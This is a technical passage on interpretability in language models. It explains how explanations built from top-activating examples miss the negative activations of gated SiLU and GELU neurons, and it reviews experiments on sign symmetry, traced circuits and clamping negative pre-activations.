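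These classes describe how a neuron's output relates to its input, which doesn't determine whether the neuron raises or lowers a token's score. A conditional enrichment neuron whose input weights match "review" lowers the score of "review" if its gate is open and the stream already points against "review". Conversely, OLMo-7B neuron 29.10900 is a conditional depletion neuron that promotes a word. When the stream points against "these" while words like "today" or "nowadays" are likely, the neuron weakens the stream's component against "these", making "these" more likely, as in "these days".

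A closed gate also reverses a neuron's class, because SiLU is then slightly negative. An enrichment neuron, for example, subtracts a little of what it reads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, added up this effect over whole layers of ten gated models. They called a neuron "strengthening" if its input and output weights were even weakly aligned, which was true of 53 to 91 per cent of neurons in the middle layers. But 62 to 83 per cent of gates were closed on a typical token. As a result, the next MLP layer cancelled, on average, 15 to 46 per cent of a change to the stream in a random direction. The layers still amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

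To check whether the closed gates were responsible, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of SiLU to zero. The average opposition ended at 2 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in a copy trained on the same text with SiLU unchanged. They also found that the layers opposed the previous layer's output about as much as they opposed other directions, so a layer that writes against an earlier one isn't necessarily rejecting its content.

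This helps explain an apparent conflict between gated models and older ones. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed weights are mostly in the early layers, while in gated models they are mostly at the end. Yet both kinds of model have layers whose output opposes what they read. In GPT-2, this opposition comes from active neurons with opposed weights, while in gated models it comes mainly from closed neurons with aligned weights.

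Gerstner and Schütze returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Weakening neurons* (2026). Weakening neurons write against what they read. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper reports that these neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. When its gate is closed, such a neuron instead adds to what it reads. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's own measurements, weakening neurons with closed gates contributed almost nothing to how a layer opposes the previous one, so they probably affect the model in some other way.

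### Which kinds of inhibition top examples can reveal

When a neuron inhibits through large positive activations, top-activating examples can show what triggers the inhibition, but not the inhibition itself. They would correctly show that the OPT neuron responds to "school" and that a GPT-2 neuron is active near years. To learn that these neurons lower the scores of those words, someone has to look at the output weights or change the activation and measure the result. If a neuron switches off an attention head, neither the examples nor the neuron's effect on word scores will reveal this, so the test has to measure the head.

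A list of top-activating examples leaves out inhibition through negative activations, such as that of the "again" neuron before words like "instead". It also leaves out the small subtractions by neurons with closed gates, which matter mainly because there are so many of these neurons. Withdrawn support is missing too, and adding the texts with the lowest activations wouldn't always recover it. If a neuron is usually at 2, sometimes falls to 0 and occasionally reaches −5, the texts where it falls to 0 are at neither end of the ranking. To find them, one has to compare the neuron's activation with its mean or with its activation on a similar text where it is active.

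## Where the standard procedure drops the negative side

Neuron 30.10972 of OLMo-7B makes "when" more likely through negative activations. The procedure of Bills and colleagues would base its description of the neuron entirely on texts where the neuron makes "when" less likely. It would leave out the neuron's negative activations at five steps, and choosing different texts would fix only one of those steps.

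### Five losses on the way to a score

Bills and colleagues rank excerpts by their highest activation. An excerpt where the "when" neuron reaches −5.28 and never rises above 0.5 therefore ranks far below one where it reaches 8, and the explainer never receives it. OpenAI's notes on the released GPT-2 XL data, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, also list random samples from several activation ranges and a fully random sample for each neuron, but the explanations don't use these samples.

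Some tokens in the selected excerpts may still have negative activations. Before the explainer sees the numbers, OpenAI's code sets negative values to zero and converts the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the neuron's highest activation. Suppose the highest activation is 8, and the dot product of the output weights with the direction for "when" is −0.1:

| Activation | Number in the prompt | Direct effect on the score of "when" |
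|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.02 |
| −0.2 | 0 | +0.02 |
| −5.28 | 0 | +0.53 |

The explainer can't distinguish the last three rows. In the prompt, OpenAI described a non-zero value as the neuron finding what it is looking for, and a higher value as a stronger match. The explainer then has to complete the phrase "this neuron activates for" in one sentence, which leaves no obvious place for a second, opposite behaviour.

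Other prompt formats also leave out the zeros. OpenAI's code can add a second list that contains only the tokens above zero. Choi and colleagues found that explainers had difficulty with long lists of tokens and numbers, so they used plain text with double braces around the most active tokens, at least three per prompt. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model components, has an explanation method called *np_max-act* that gives the explainer the most active token and a window of 24 tokens around it. These prompts are shorter and easier to read, but they don't distinguish a token at −5.28 from any other unmarked token.

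In OpenAI's top-and-random test, five of the ten texts are top-activating excerpts too, and the other five are random. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues show how little five random excerpts can reveal. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test exposes the error only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share q of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is:

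1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

For a word that occurs in one excerpt in 1,000, this is about 0.5 per cent, and it is the same for a strong negative activation that is equally rare.

Finally, the simulator can't predict anything below 0, yet OpenAI's code compares its predictions with the real activations as they were before rescaling, negative values included. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a tenth of the test tokens, −5 on another tenth and 0 on the rest. A simulator that predicts 10 on exactly the positive tokens and 0 everywhere else scores 0.75. If only one token in 100 is at −5, it scores 0.95. A description can therefore ignore a neuron's strongest negative activations and still rank among the best, if they are rare in the test texts. If a simulator predicts 0 on every token, as it might for a neuron that is only ever negative on them, the correlation is undefined, so there is no score.

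Choi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by also collecting the excerpts with the most negative activations and having the explainer describe them separately. They did this because Llama's neurons are gated. Most other work includes only a description of the positive activations.

### What neuron browsers show of the lower range

Several public tools let people read the texts that activate a neuron. Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, shows the top activations of every neuron in a range of models and, according to Gerstner and Schütze, little else. Similarly, the public dataset *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* has the 64 highest-ranked examples for each neuron in Pythia-12B, with activations from about 0 to 61.8.

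OpenAI's neuron viewer shows texts from several parts of a neuron's activation range, for example the top 0.1 per cent and the bottom 50 per cent. If a neuron is below zero on most tokens, every text from the bottom half has a negative activation. But a random sample from the bottom half shows typical values for that half and will usually miss the lowest ones.

OpenAI's data also have an error that matters for small negative values. In August 2023, OpenAI discovered that it had run the GPT-2 models with a different implementation of GELU from the original. In GPT-2 Small, the recorded activations were off by 0.009 at the median, and one in 100 was off by at least 0.084, half the depth of GELU's dip. An error of this size hardly affects a top activation of 5 or 10, but anyone studying the dip should recompute the activations.

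Neuronpedia mainly covers features of sparse autoencoders. Its feature pages include a list headed "negative logits", which shows tokens that become less likely when the feature is active. On the page of one feature that strongly raises the score of "max", this list contains fragments such as "borne" (−0.75) and "sembly" (−0.71). The list is easy to mistake for the feature's negative side, but this feature uses ReLU, so its activation is never negative.

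### The argument for describing only the top

The procedure has a reasonable argument behind it, with four premises:

1. A neuron matters most where it is most active.
2. Negative activations are too small to matter.
3. A positive activation means that some concept is present, and any other value means that it is absent.
4. People can understand the top of a neuron's range better than the rest.

If all four are true, a description of the top-activating examples covers the neuron's important behavior, and the remaining texts add little. The argument is strongest for ReLU neurons, which have no negative activations, and nearly as strong for the GELU neurons of GPT-2 XL, for which OpenAI designed the procedure.

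### Effect at the top and effect in total

A neuron's direct effect is proportional to its activation, so an activation of 8 changes a token's score 20 times as much as an activation of 0.4. Someone with time to read only five texts should therefore read the ones with the largest activations.

But those five texts may account for very little of what the neuron does overall. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the top of the ranking:

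| Images, ranked by activation | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent has more than seven times the average effect, so the premise is right about individual inputs, but the other images together account for more than 98 per cent of the effect. The effect is more concentrated in deeper layers. The top tenth of images accounts for 12 per cent of it in the first layer and 39 per cent in the last group of layers. OpenAI's five excerpts per neuron are one in 12,000, a smaller fraction than any in the table.

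These percentages may not carry over to language models. A neuron that is close to zero on nearly all tokens would have more of its effect at its largest activations. ResNet-50 also uses ReLU, so the missing effect comes from moderate positive activations. The experiment therefore isn't evidence about negative activations, but it does show that a neuron's largest activations can be a poor guide to its total effect. In a gated neuron, the top-activating examples may not include the largest direct effects, because an activation of −8 changes a score as much as an activation of 8.

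### The size of negative values

The second premise is nearly true for a single activation in a GELU model. The highest activation in the Pythia-12B dataset is more than 350 times the magnitude of GELU's lowest possible value.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia models, which use GELU. They wrote that many of their intuitions involved "thinking of GELU as essentially the same activation as a ReLU", and they accepted this as a working assumption. They often plotted pre-activations instead of activations, partly because strongly negative pre-activations all produce activations near zero, which show up as a huge spike in a plot of activations.

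They also had a doubt about it, because GELU works better than ReLU in practice. This may just be because GELU is easier to train, but they speculated that the "bowl" of the curve near zero "may allow the model to express more complex non-linear functions". They hoped others would find case studies.

The bowl could help because GELU is close to a quadratic there:

GELU(x) ≈ x/2 + 0.4x²

Suppose two neurons have the same output weights but opposite reading weights, so that one has the pre-activation x and the other −x. The terms x/2 and −x/2 cancel, and together the neurons write about 0.8x² times their output weights. For x = 0.5, their activations are 0.346 and −0.154, which add up to 0.191. For x = 0.25, the sum is 0.049, about a quarter as much, as expected for a square. If the negative activations were clamped to zero, the sums would be 0.346 and 0.150, and the pair would no longer compute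 a square. A network can use squares to multiply two numbers, since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. This example only shows what small negative values make possible, and trained models may not use them this way.

Small values can also add up, and the retraining experiment by Dam and Gopalakrishnan suggests that they do in gated models, where most gates are closed on a typical token. When the gate is open, a gated neuron's negative activations have no lower limit, so the premise that they are small has no mathematical basis and needs to be tested by experiment.

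### Positive activation as a sign of presence

The idea that a neuron detects something, and is otherwise silent, fits a simple model of what neurons compute. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only if two features occur together, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower":

activation = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Here x and y are each 1 if their feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The activation is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "not found". With GELU in place of ReLU, the activation is 0.84 for both features, 0 for one and −0.16 for neither. The negative value distinguishes neither feature from only one, but reading it as "not found" is not a serious mistake.

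In gated neurons, the sign of the activation is a convention, and both positive and negative activations can represent something in the text. Choi and colleagues show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose highest activations are on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". Its most negative activations are on places in the north-western United States, such as Puget Sound and Kent, Washington. The standard procedure's scale from 0 to 10 gives a passage about Puget Sound the same 0 as one with no geography. The explainer would probably describe the neuron as responding to the word "east" and miss the contrast between the two coasts.

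### How well people understand the top

Bills and colleagues got lower scores when they added texts that activated the neuron less, and human readers have similar trouble. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations but quickly lose that understanding over a wider range. A precise description of part of the range may well be more useful than a vague one of all of it.

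A neuron's top-activating examples can be easy to understand but unrepresentative. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M that activates on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 highest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Reading only those 20 examples would give a clear but badly incomplete idea of the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar neuron in ResNet-50, with its highest activations on snow and skiing and its lower ones on dog-like animals.

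This evidence about readability also concerns the middle of the range, where a neuron is weakly active for many reasons. A gated neuron's most negative activations are extremes too, and could be just as easy to describe as its most positive ones. For the OLMo "again" neuron, Gerstner and Schütze found a pattern in the large negative activations but none in the largest positive ones, so the negative side is easier to describe.

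### Errors on the positive side

Explanations can also fail for positive activations, which they are supposed to cover. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 (OpenAI announced a lower count, just over 1,000). For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the explanation.

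On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the text that fitted its explanation (the precision), and 50 per cent of the text that activated it fitted the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday. Within this top group, neurons with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

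The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as active. An activation of 0.01 on an unrelated word is as much of an error as an activation of 5, although the smaller one barely affects the output. The test also counts negative activations as inactive, so it misses them just as the procedure it evaluates does. This matters little in GPT-2 XL, but in a gated model the same test would count an activation of −5.28 as inactive.

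Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations suggest. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is", copied the chosen neurons' activations into a run on "The year after 2023 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. In tasks on verb tense and capital cities, neurons chosen for their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and they did better than random only for numbers. Neurons chosen because their real activations matched the concept had a much larger effect, so some neurons did matter for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor way to find them.

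A low score for a gated neuron isn't evidence that it has an important negative side, because the description of its positive side may be bad. Adding a description of the negative side wouldn't correct that description.

### What a search of descriptions can miss

Errors and omissions in neuron descriptions cause problems when people search the descriptions to find relevant neurons. Suppose someone wants to know why OLMo-7B continued a sentence with "when", and searches for "when" or "expressions of time". The search would probably miss neuron 30.10972, which helped to produce the word, because its description summarises texts where its activation was strongly positive, and those texts lack the time-related words that make it negative.

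Ranking neurons by their calculated effect on the answer, as Arora and colleagues did, would find this neuron, because the calculation includes negative activations. But its description would be about the wrong texts, so a reader might dismiss the neuron as irrelevant or conclude that the model was responding to something that wasn't in the sentence.

Choi and colleagues described each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations, which makes more neurons searchable. This doesn't help find neurons that affect an answer through moderate activations, so a search that finds no neuron for deception or bias doesn't show that the model has none.

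## How much work the large negative activations of gated neurons do

In a model with gated neurons, negative activations should account for about half of the average neuron's squared activation. This follows from sign symmetry and the way such models are trained, so no measurement is needed. Researchers have only partly worked out how the negative half is divided among the neurons, which the average doesn't show.

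### Why the average is one half

Flipping the signs of a gated neuron's input and output weights changes the sign of all its activations but not the model's behaviour. Developers usually start training from random weights, with positive and negative values equally likely, so a neuron and its sign-flipped version are equally likely starting points.

Training preserves this balance. If two copies of a network differ only in that one neuron is reversed in the second, they make the same predictions. Their gradients (the slopes the optimiser uses to change each weight) have opposite signs for that neuron's input and output weights, and are otherwise the same. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the two versions of the neuron remain mirror images. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides a running average of each gradient by the square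 root of a running average of the squared gradient. Reversing the gradient changes only the sign of this ratio, so Adam also preserves the mirror image.

If 80 per cent of a neuron's squared activation is negative in one copy, 20 per cent is negative in the other. Training is equally likely to produce either copy, so the expected negative share is 50 per cent, whatever the split. Each neuron's sign is in effect a separate coin toss. In a model with 458,752 neurons, such as Llama-3.1-8B, chance would move the average share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if every neuron's activations were entirely positive or entirely negative. The negative share of the total squared activation could be further from half if a few very active neurons dominate the total.

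The same reasoning applies to any quantity whose positive and negative values swap when a neuron is reversed, such as how often its activation is negative, how much its negative activations change a token's score, or whether its strongest activation is negative. About half of all gated neurons write most to the residual stream on text at the negative end of the ranking, which a search for top-activating examples doesn't cover.

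Training can upset a balance in the initial weights. In the GELU models of Oh and colleagues, most neurons' output weights came to point against the direction the neurons read within the first few per cent of training. Training can favour one direction because reversing only the output weights changes what a network computes. Reversing both the input and the output weights of a gated neuron leaves the computation unchanged, so nothing in training favours either version.

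### Half of every neuron, or all of half the neurons

If every neuron in a model has equally strong positive and negative activations, the average is one half. Top-activating examples then cover half of what each neuron does, and a full description needs both the positive and negative activations. A very different model could have the same average.

If only one sign of each neuron's activation mattered, and that sign were negative for half of the neurons, then half of the descriptions based on top-activating examples would be complete. The other half would describe texts on which the neuron has almost no effect. One description per neuron would be enough if someone first flipped the sign of the neurons whose negative activations matter.

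Two neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B seem to fit the one-sided picture. In what they call a quick analysis, Gerstner and Schütze compared the neurons' weights with the vectors for words. One neuron activates on "Thailand", and its gate and output weights both match that word, so its activation there should be positive. The other activates on "Italy", and its gate weights match that word, but its input and output weights match it only after a change of sign. Its activation on "Italy" should therefore be negative, which would strengthen the concept by subtracting the output weights. Both neurons appear to strengthen the concept they activate on, but the usual procedure would describe only the Thailand neuron correctly.

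The sign of a neuron's activation can differ between publications. In the 2025 paper by Gerstner and Schütze, the extreme activations of the "again" neuron are 5.12 and −3.48, while in GLUScope they are −5.12 and 3.48 on the same kinds of text. This is probably because the weights were processed differently, so that the gate and input weights point in similar directions in GLUScope.

### An estimate for a single neuron

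How one-sided a neuron is depends on how its gate and input values vary together. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The input value u then equals ρg + √(1 − ρ²)z, where g is the gate value and z is independent of g.

Plot each token as a point with the coordinates g and z. The points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, so the probability of landing in a wedge is proportional to its angle. The gate is open in the half-plane where g is positive, which has an angle of π. Within that half-plane, u is negative in a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(ρ). Therefore:

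P(u < 0 when g > 0) = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 1/2 if the values are uncorrelated and 1/3 if ρ = 0.5. But the negative activations are also smaller when ρ is positive, because the largest gate values then tend to come with positive input values. If a closed gate gives exactly zero and an open gate passes g on unchanged, the negative share of the squared activation is:

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π − 3ρ√(1 − ρ²) / (π(1 + 2ρ²))

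| Correlation of gate and input values | Negative activations, when the gate is open | Negative share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.7% |

A moderate positive correlation is enough to make a neuron nearly one-sided by this measure, even though its activation is still often negative. The same holds for negative correlations, with the signs reversed.

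### Why nearly orthogonal weights don't settle it

If the residual stream varied equally in all directions, ρ would equal the cosine between the neuron's gate and input weights. Gerstner and Schütze found that this cosine is close to zero for most neurons in all 12 gated models they examined, though almost every layer has many exceptions. Under that assumption, most neurons would have two equally strong sides. Random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly orthogonal, so the result doesn't by itself show that models learn to make the two sets of weights orthogonal.

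Real activations can differ from this estimate because the stream doesn't vary equally in all directions, and because orthogonal weights can still respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In their two-dimensional example, the gate weights are (1, 0), the input weights are (0, 1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.7 to both. The neuron then has a positive activation in only a quarter of the plane, rather than the half it would cover if both sets of weights were the same. This makes it a more precise detector.

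Double checking also makes the gate and input values correlated. Suppose the gate value is c + n₁ and the input value is c + n₂, where c is the strength of the concept and n₁ and n₂ are unrelated noise. If c, n₁ and n₂ have equal variance, the correlation ρ is 0.5, and only about 6 per cent of the squared activation is negative, even though the gate and input weights are at a right angle.

The mean gate and input values also needn't be zero. Most gates in the models studied by Dam and Gopalakrishnan are closed on a typical token, so the mean gate value of many neurons is probably below zero. If it is one standard deviation below zero and ρ is 0.5, the chance of a negative input value when the gate is open falls from 33 to about 20 per cent. Even without any correlation, only 16 per cent of input values are negative if their mean is one standard deviation above zero.

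A neuron that responds to something rare may be close to zero on nearly all tokens and reach large values on a few. A normal distribution describes its common values much better than the rare, large ones that explanations are based on.

### Measured frequencies

A direct test is possible with the dataset of OLMo-7B's activations that Gerstner and Schütze released with GLUScope. It covers 45,734 texts with a total of about 20 million tokens. For each of the model's 352,256 neurons, it contains the frequency of every sign combination, the average activation within each combination, and the 16 texts with the most extreme values.

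They used the dataset to show that neurons whose output weights point against their input weights tend to have open gates more often. This gives these neurons more opportunities for large negative activations. But they discuss frequencies in detail only for the "again" neuron, whose activations mostly combine an open gate with a negative input value. Neither they nor, apparently, anyone else has published how the frequencies vary across the whole model.

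Frequencies alone could mislead, because they count small and large activations equally. Suppose a neuron's gate is closed on three quarters of tokens, and its input value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of its activations are negative, but three quarters of those come from a closed gate and are usually small. The averages in the dataset offer a way around this. Multiplying the frequency of each combination by the size of its average activation gives that combination's share of the neuron's total output:

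negative share = (f₊₋|a₊₋| + f₋₊|a₋₊|) / (f₊₊|a₊₊| + f₊₋|a₊₋| + f₋₊|a₋₊| + f₋₋|a₋₋|)

Here f is the frequency, a is the average activation, and the two signs are the signs of the gate value and the input value. Neurons would typically be two-sided if most had shares close to one half, and one-sided if most had shares close to 0 or 1. Reversing a neuron wouldn't affect this test, because it would only turn a share of 0.1, for example, into 0.9.

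### What the two sides respond to

Choi and colleagues, who described the positive and negative sides of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write that the two are "often related". Their main example is the neuron with "east coast" on its positive side and Puget Sound on its negative side, which they call "West/East coast". Its positive examples also include a countdown to a television premiere with the time offset −0500, which is US Eastern time in winter. Another mentions the eastern Sierra, which is in California, so "east" fits the positive side better than "East Coast". The two sides are roughly opposites, but the negative side consists of places in a small region, while the positive side consists of various uses of a direction.

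Arora and colleagues list the descriptions of many more neurons in the same family of models, because they were looking for neurons that help a verb agree with its subject. The relation between the two sides varies widely:

| Neuron | Positive side | Negative side | Apparent relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5918 | "each", "one", "every one" | "none of" | Opposites |
| 20.7715 | "there", introducing a story | "exist" | Related meaning |
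| 29.10537 | Before Dutch "zijn" (a form of "be") | Before Italian "siano" and English "'m" (also forms of "be") | Same function, different languages |
| 30.13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | German and Ukrainian plural forms | Both plural |
| 25.8600 | "Times" | Words that introduce lists or examples | None visible |
| 31.5187 | "There", "Here" | The letter "G" in the context of train stations | None visible |

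Even when a neuron's positive and negative activations share a function, their direct effects on the output are opposite. Neuron 29.10537 adds its output weights before "zijn" and subtracts them before "siano", so it can't simply be raising the scores of all forms of "be". It may help the model choose the right language, but the descriptions alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The unrelated pairs are harder to interpret. A language model wrote most of these descriptions from the extreme examples on each side, so some may be wrong or miss a connection. A neuron may also really do two unrelated jobs. It can write in one direction for one job and in the opposite direction for the other, as long as the two don't occur on the same token, because its activation has only one sign on each token.

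### One side is often much larger

Gerstner and Schütze report that for many of the neurons they studied closely, the strongest activation on one side was much larger than on the other, and that the larger side was often easier to interpret. These are five of their six main examples, all from OLMo-7B:

| Neuron | Word it promotes | Cosine of gate and input weights | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
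|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | "well" | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | "these" | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | "there" | −0.03 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | "when" | −0.45 | 2.67 | −6.14 |

In four of them, the larger extreme is more than five times the smaller one. The smaller side can also look unrelated. For example, the most negative activation of neuron 29.10900 is in a French sentence about the colour of a dress. A second description would add little for neurons like this.

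The neuron that promotes "there" is the most informative of the five. Its gate and input weights are almost orthogonal, so the simple estimate predicts positive and negative activations of equal size, but its strongest positive activation is six times as large as its strongest negative one. Double checking could explain this, since the two sets of weights detect different signs that a word about place should follow.

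These neurons aren't a representative sample, since all of them have unusually clear effects on particular words. Four of the five also have a cosine similarity between their gate and input weights of about 0.5 in absolute value, while for most neurons in the model it is close to zero. One-sided neurons may therefore be less common in the whole model than in this sample.

Choi and colleagues pooled the description scores for both sides of each neuron, and in layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 the pooled scores have two peaks, one high and one low. This could happen because many neurons have one side that is easy to describe and one that isn't, or because some neurons are easy to describe on both sides and others on neither. Comparing the two scores for each neuron would distinguish these cases.

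### Negative activations in traced circuits

The size of a negative activation doesn't show whether it helps a model give a particular answer. Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because their method for finding important neurons can rate a negative activation as highly as a positive one. The method multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's score with respect to that activation, calculated in a simplified copy of the model.

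They mark the sign of each of the 23 neurons they picked out for the Dallas question. Thirteen are negative:

| Group | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4 | 2 |
| State | 4 | 2 |
| Dallas | 1 | 1 |
| Texas | 1 | 1 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 1 |
| Say Austin | 0 | 3 |

This is close to the even split expected from sign symmetry. One of the 13 is the neuron for "is" in statements about state capitals, which could change the model's answer on its own. Its description comes from its most negative activations. Describing only positive activations would have given all 13 neurons labels for texts on which they do something else.

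Negative activations were also prominent when the researchers asked the model for opposites of words such as "big" and "hot" in nine languages. They looked for neurons whose contribution distinguished one language from the others. In seven of the nine languages, the largest contribution among the listed neurons came from a negative activation. The largest contribution in any language came from neuron 31.742, which accounted for 24 per cent of the score on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others.

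Their addition experiment gives some evidence on how often both sides of one neuron are useful. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They calculated the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random sum ending in a given digit than on one ending in another digit. A probability of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative about that digit, and they listed the neurons with a probability of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. The list has 26 negative sides and 18 positive sides, counting each side of a neuron once.

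These belong to 40 neurons, because four neurons appear with both signs:

| Neuron | Last digit, negative side | Average contribution | Last digit, positive side | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.10677 | 1 | 2.40% | 2 | −0.13% |
| 28.10436 | 7 | 1.70% | 6 | 0.36% |
| 28.9154 | 8 | 1.20% | 7 | 0.31% |
| 31.9428 | 6 | −1.17% | 5 | 0.50% |

(The negative side of neuron 31.9428 also distinguishes sums ending in 5, where its average contribution is zero.)

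In all four neurons, the positive and negative activations respond to neighbouring digits, and the negative activations have the larger effect. This relation would be hard to guess from the neurons' descriptions. Neuron 28.10436, for example, has "days of the week" on its positive side and years such as 2017 and 1797 on its negative side. The only clue to its role in adding numbers is that these years end in 7, the digit its negative activations track. The usual procedure, which uses only the top-activating examples, would have described the weaker positive side and missed this clue.

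The other 36 neurons met the threshold on one side only. So most of the useful neurons worked mainly through one sign on this task, more often negative than positive. The experiment used only sums as prompts, so the other sign may still matter for other kinds of text.

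## How much the small negative values of GELU and SiLU matter

GELU and SiLU never return values below about −0.28, whereas gated neurons can have large negative activations. Removing the small negative values of GELU and SiLU has little effect on the model for most neurons, but a larger effect for a few. Removing them from 1 per cent of neurons brought Llama-3.1-8B close to chance accuracy on one grammar test. However, models that continue training without any of these values perform almost as well as before.

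### Choosing the neurons

The main evidence that trained models use these values comes from Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied "Wasserstein neurons", which some of them had described earlier. To find these neurons, they ran a model on Wikipedia text and recorded each neuron's input to GELU or SiLU, which is the pre-activation in a plain neuron and the gate value in a gated one.

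They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between those values and a standard normal distribution. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move to form a bell curve, so it is close to zero if they already form one and larger if they fall into separate clumps. The Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances in each layer, usually the top 1 per cent, which is about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

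The distance stands in for another property, which Kong and colleagues call mapping difficulty. For a pair of tokens, let x be the vectors that the neuron reads and y the numbers it computes from them. Mapping difficulty is the average, over many random pairs, of

(|y₁ − y₂| / median output difference) ÷ (‖x₁ − x₂‖ / largest input difference)

A high value means the neuron responds very differently to similar inputs. The two measures mostly pick out the same neurons. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 67 to 83 per cent of the neurons in the top 1 per cent by either measure are in the top 1 per cent by both. Choosing neurons by mapping difficulty gave similar results in the experiments below.

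In models with GELU or SiLU, the values of Wasserstein neurons differ from a bell curve mostly on the negative side. This pattern is weaker in OPT-1.3B, where ReLU would set all negative values to zero.

### Clamping only the negative side

Kong and colleagues then set the Wasserstein neurons' negative values to zero just before GELU or SiLU and left everything else unchanged. With SiLU, a gate value of −1 now gives 0 instead of −0.269, while a gate value of 2 still gives 1.762.

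They compared this with clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, over ten random draws. They also clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the model's perplexity rose by the same amount. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 6.5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. To match the effect of 1 per cent of Wasserstein neurons, they had to clamp about 50 per cent of all neurons in Mistral-7B, 20 per cent in Qwen3-8B, and 35 or 40 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B (the paper gives both figures).

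They tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. The model is right if it gives that one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

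| Model and test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | 1% random neurons | Many low-distance neurons, same perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Mistral-7B, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
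| Qwen3-8B, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 81.3% |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell from about 34 percentage points above chance to about 5. They lost much less on BLiMP, so they didn't lose grammatical ability in general. Llama's BLiMP errors increased most on subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words the reader can supply). The early layers mattered most for both tests.

Kong and colleagues also ran eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The average accuracies are:

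| Model | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | 1% random neurons | Many low-distance neurons, same perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 69.9% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 73.2% |

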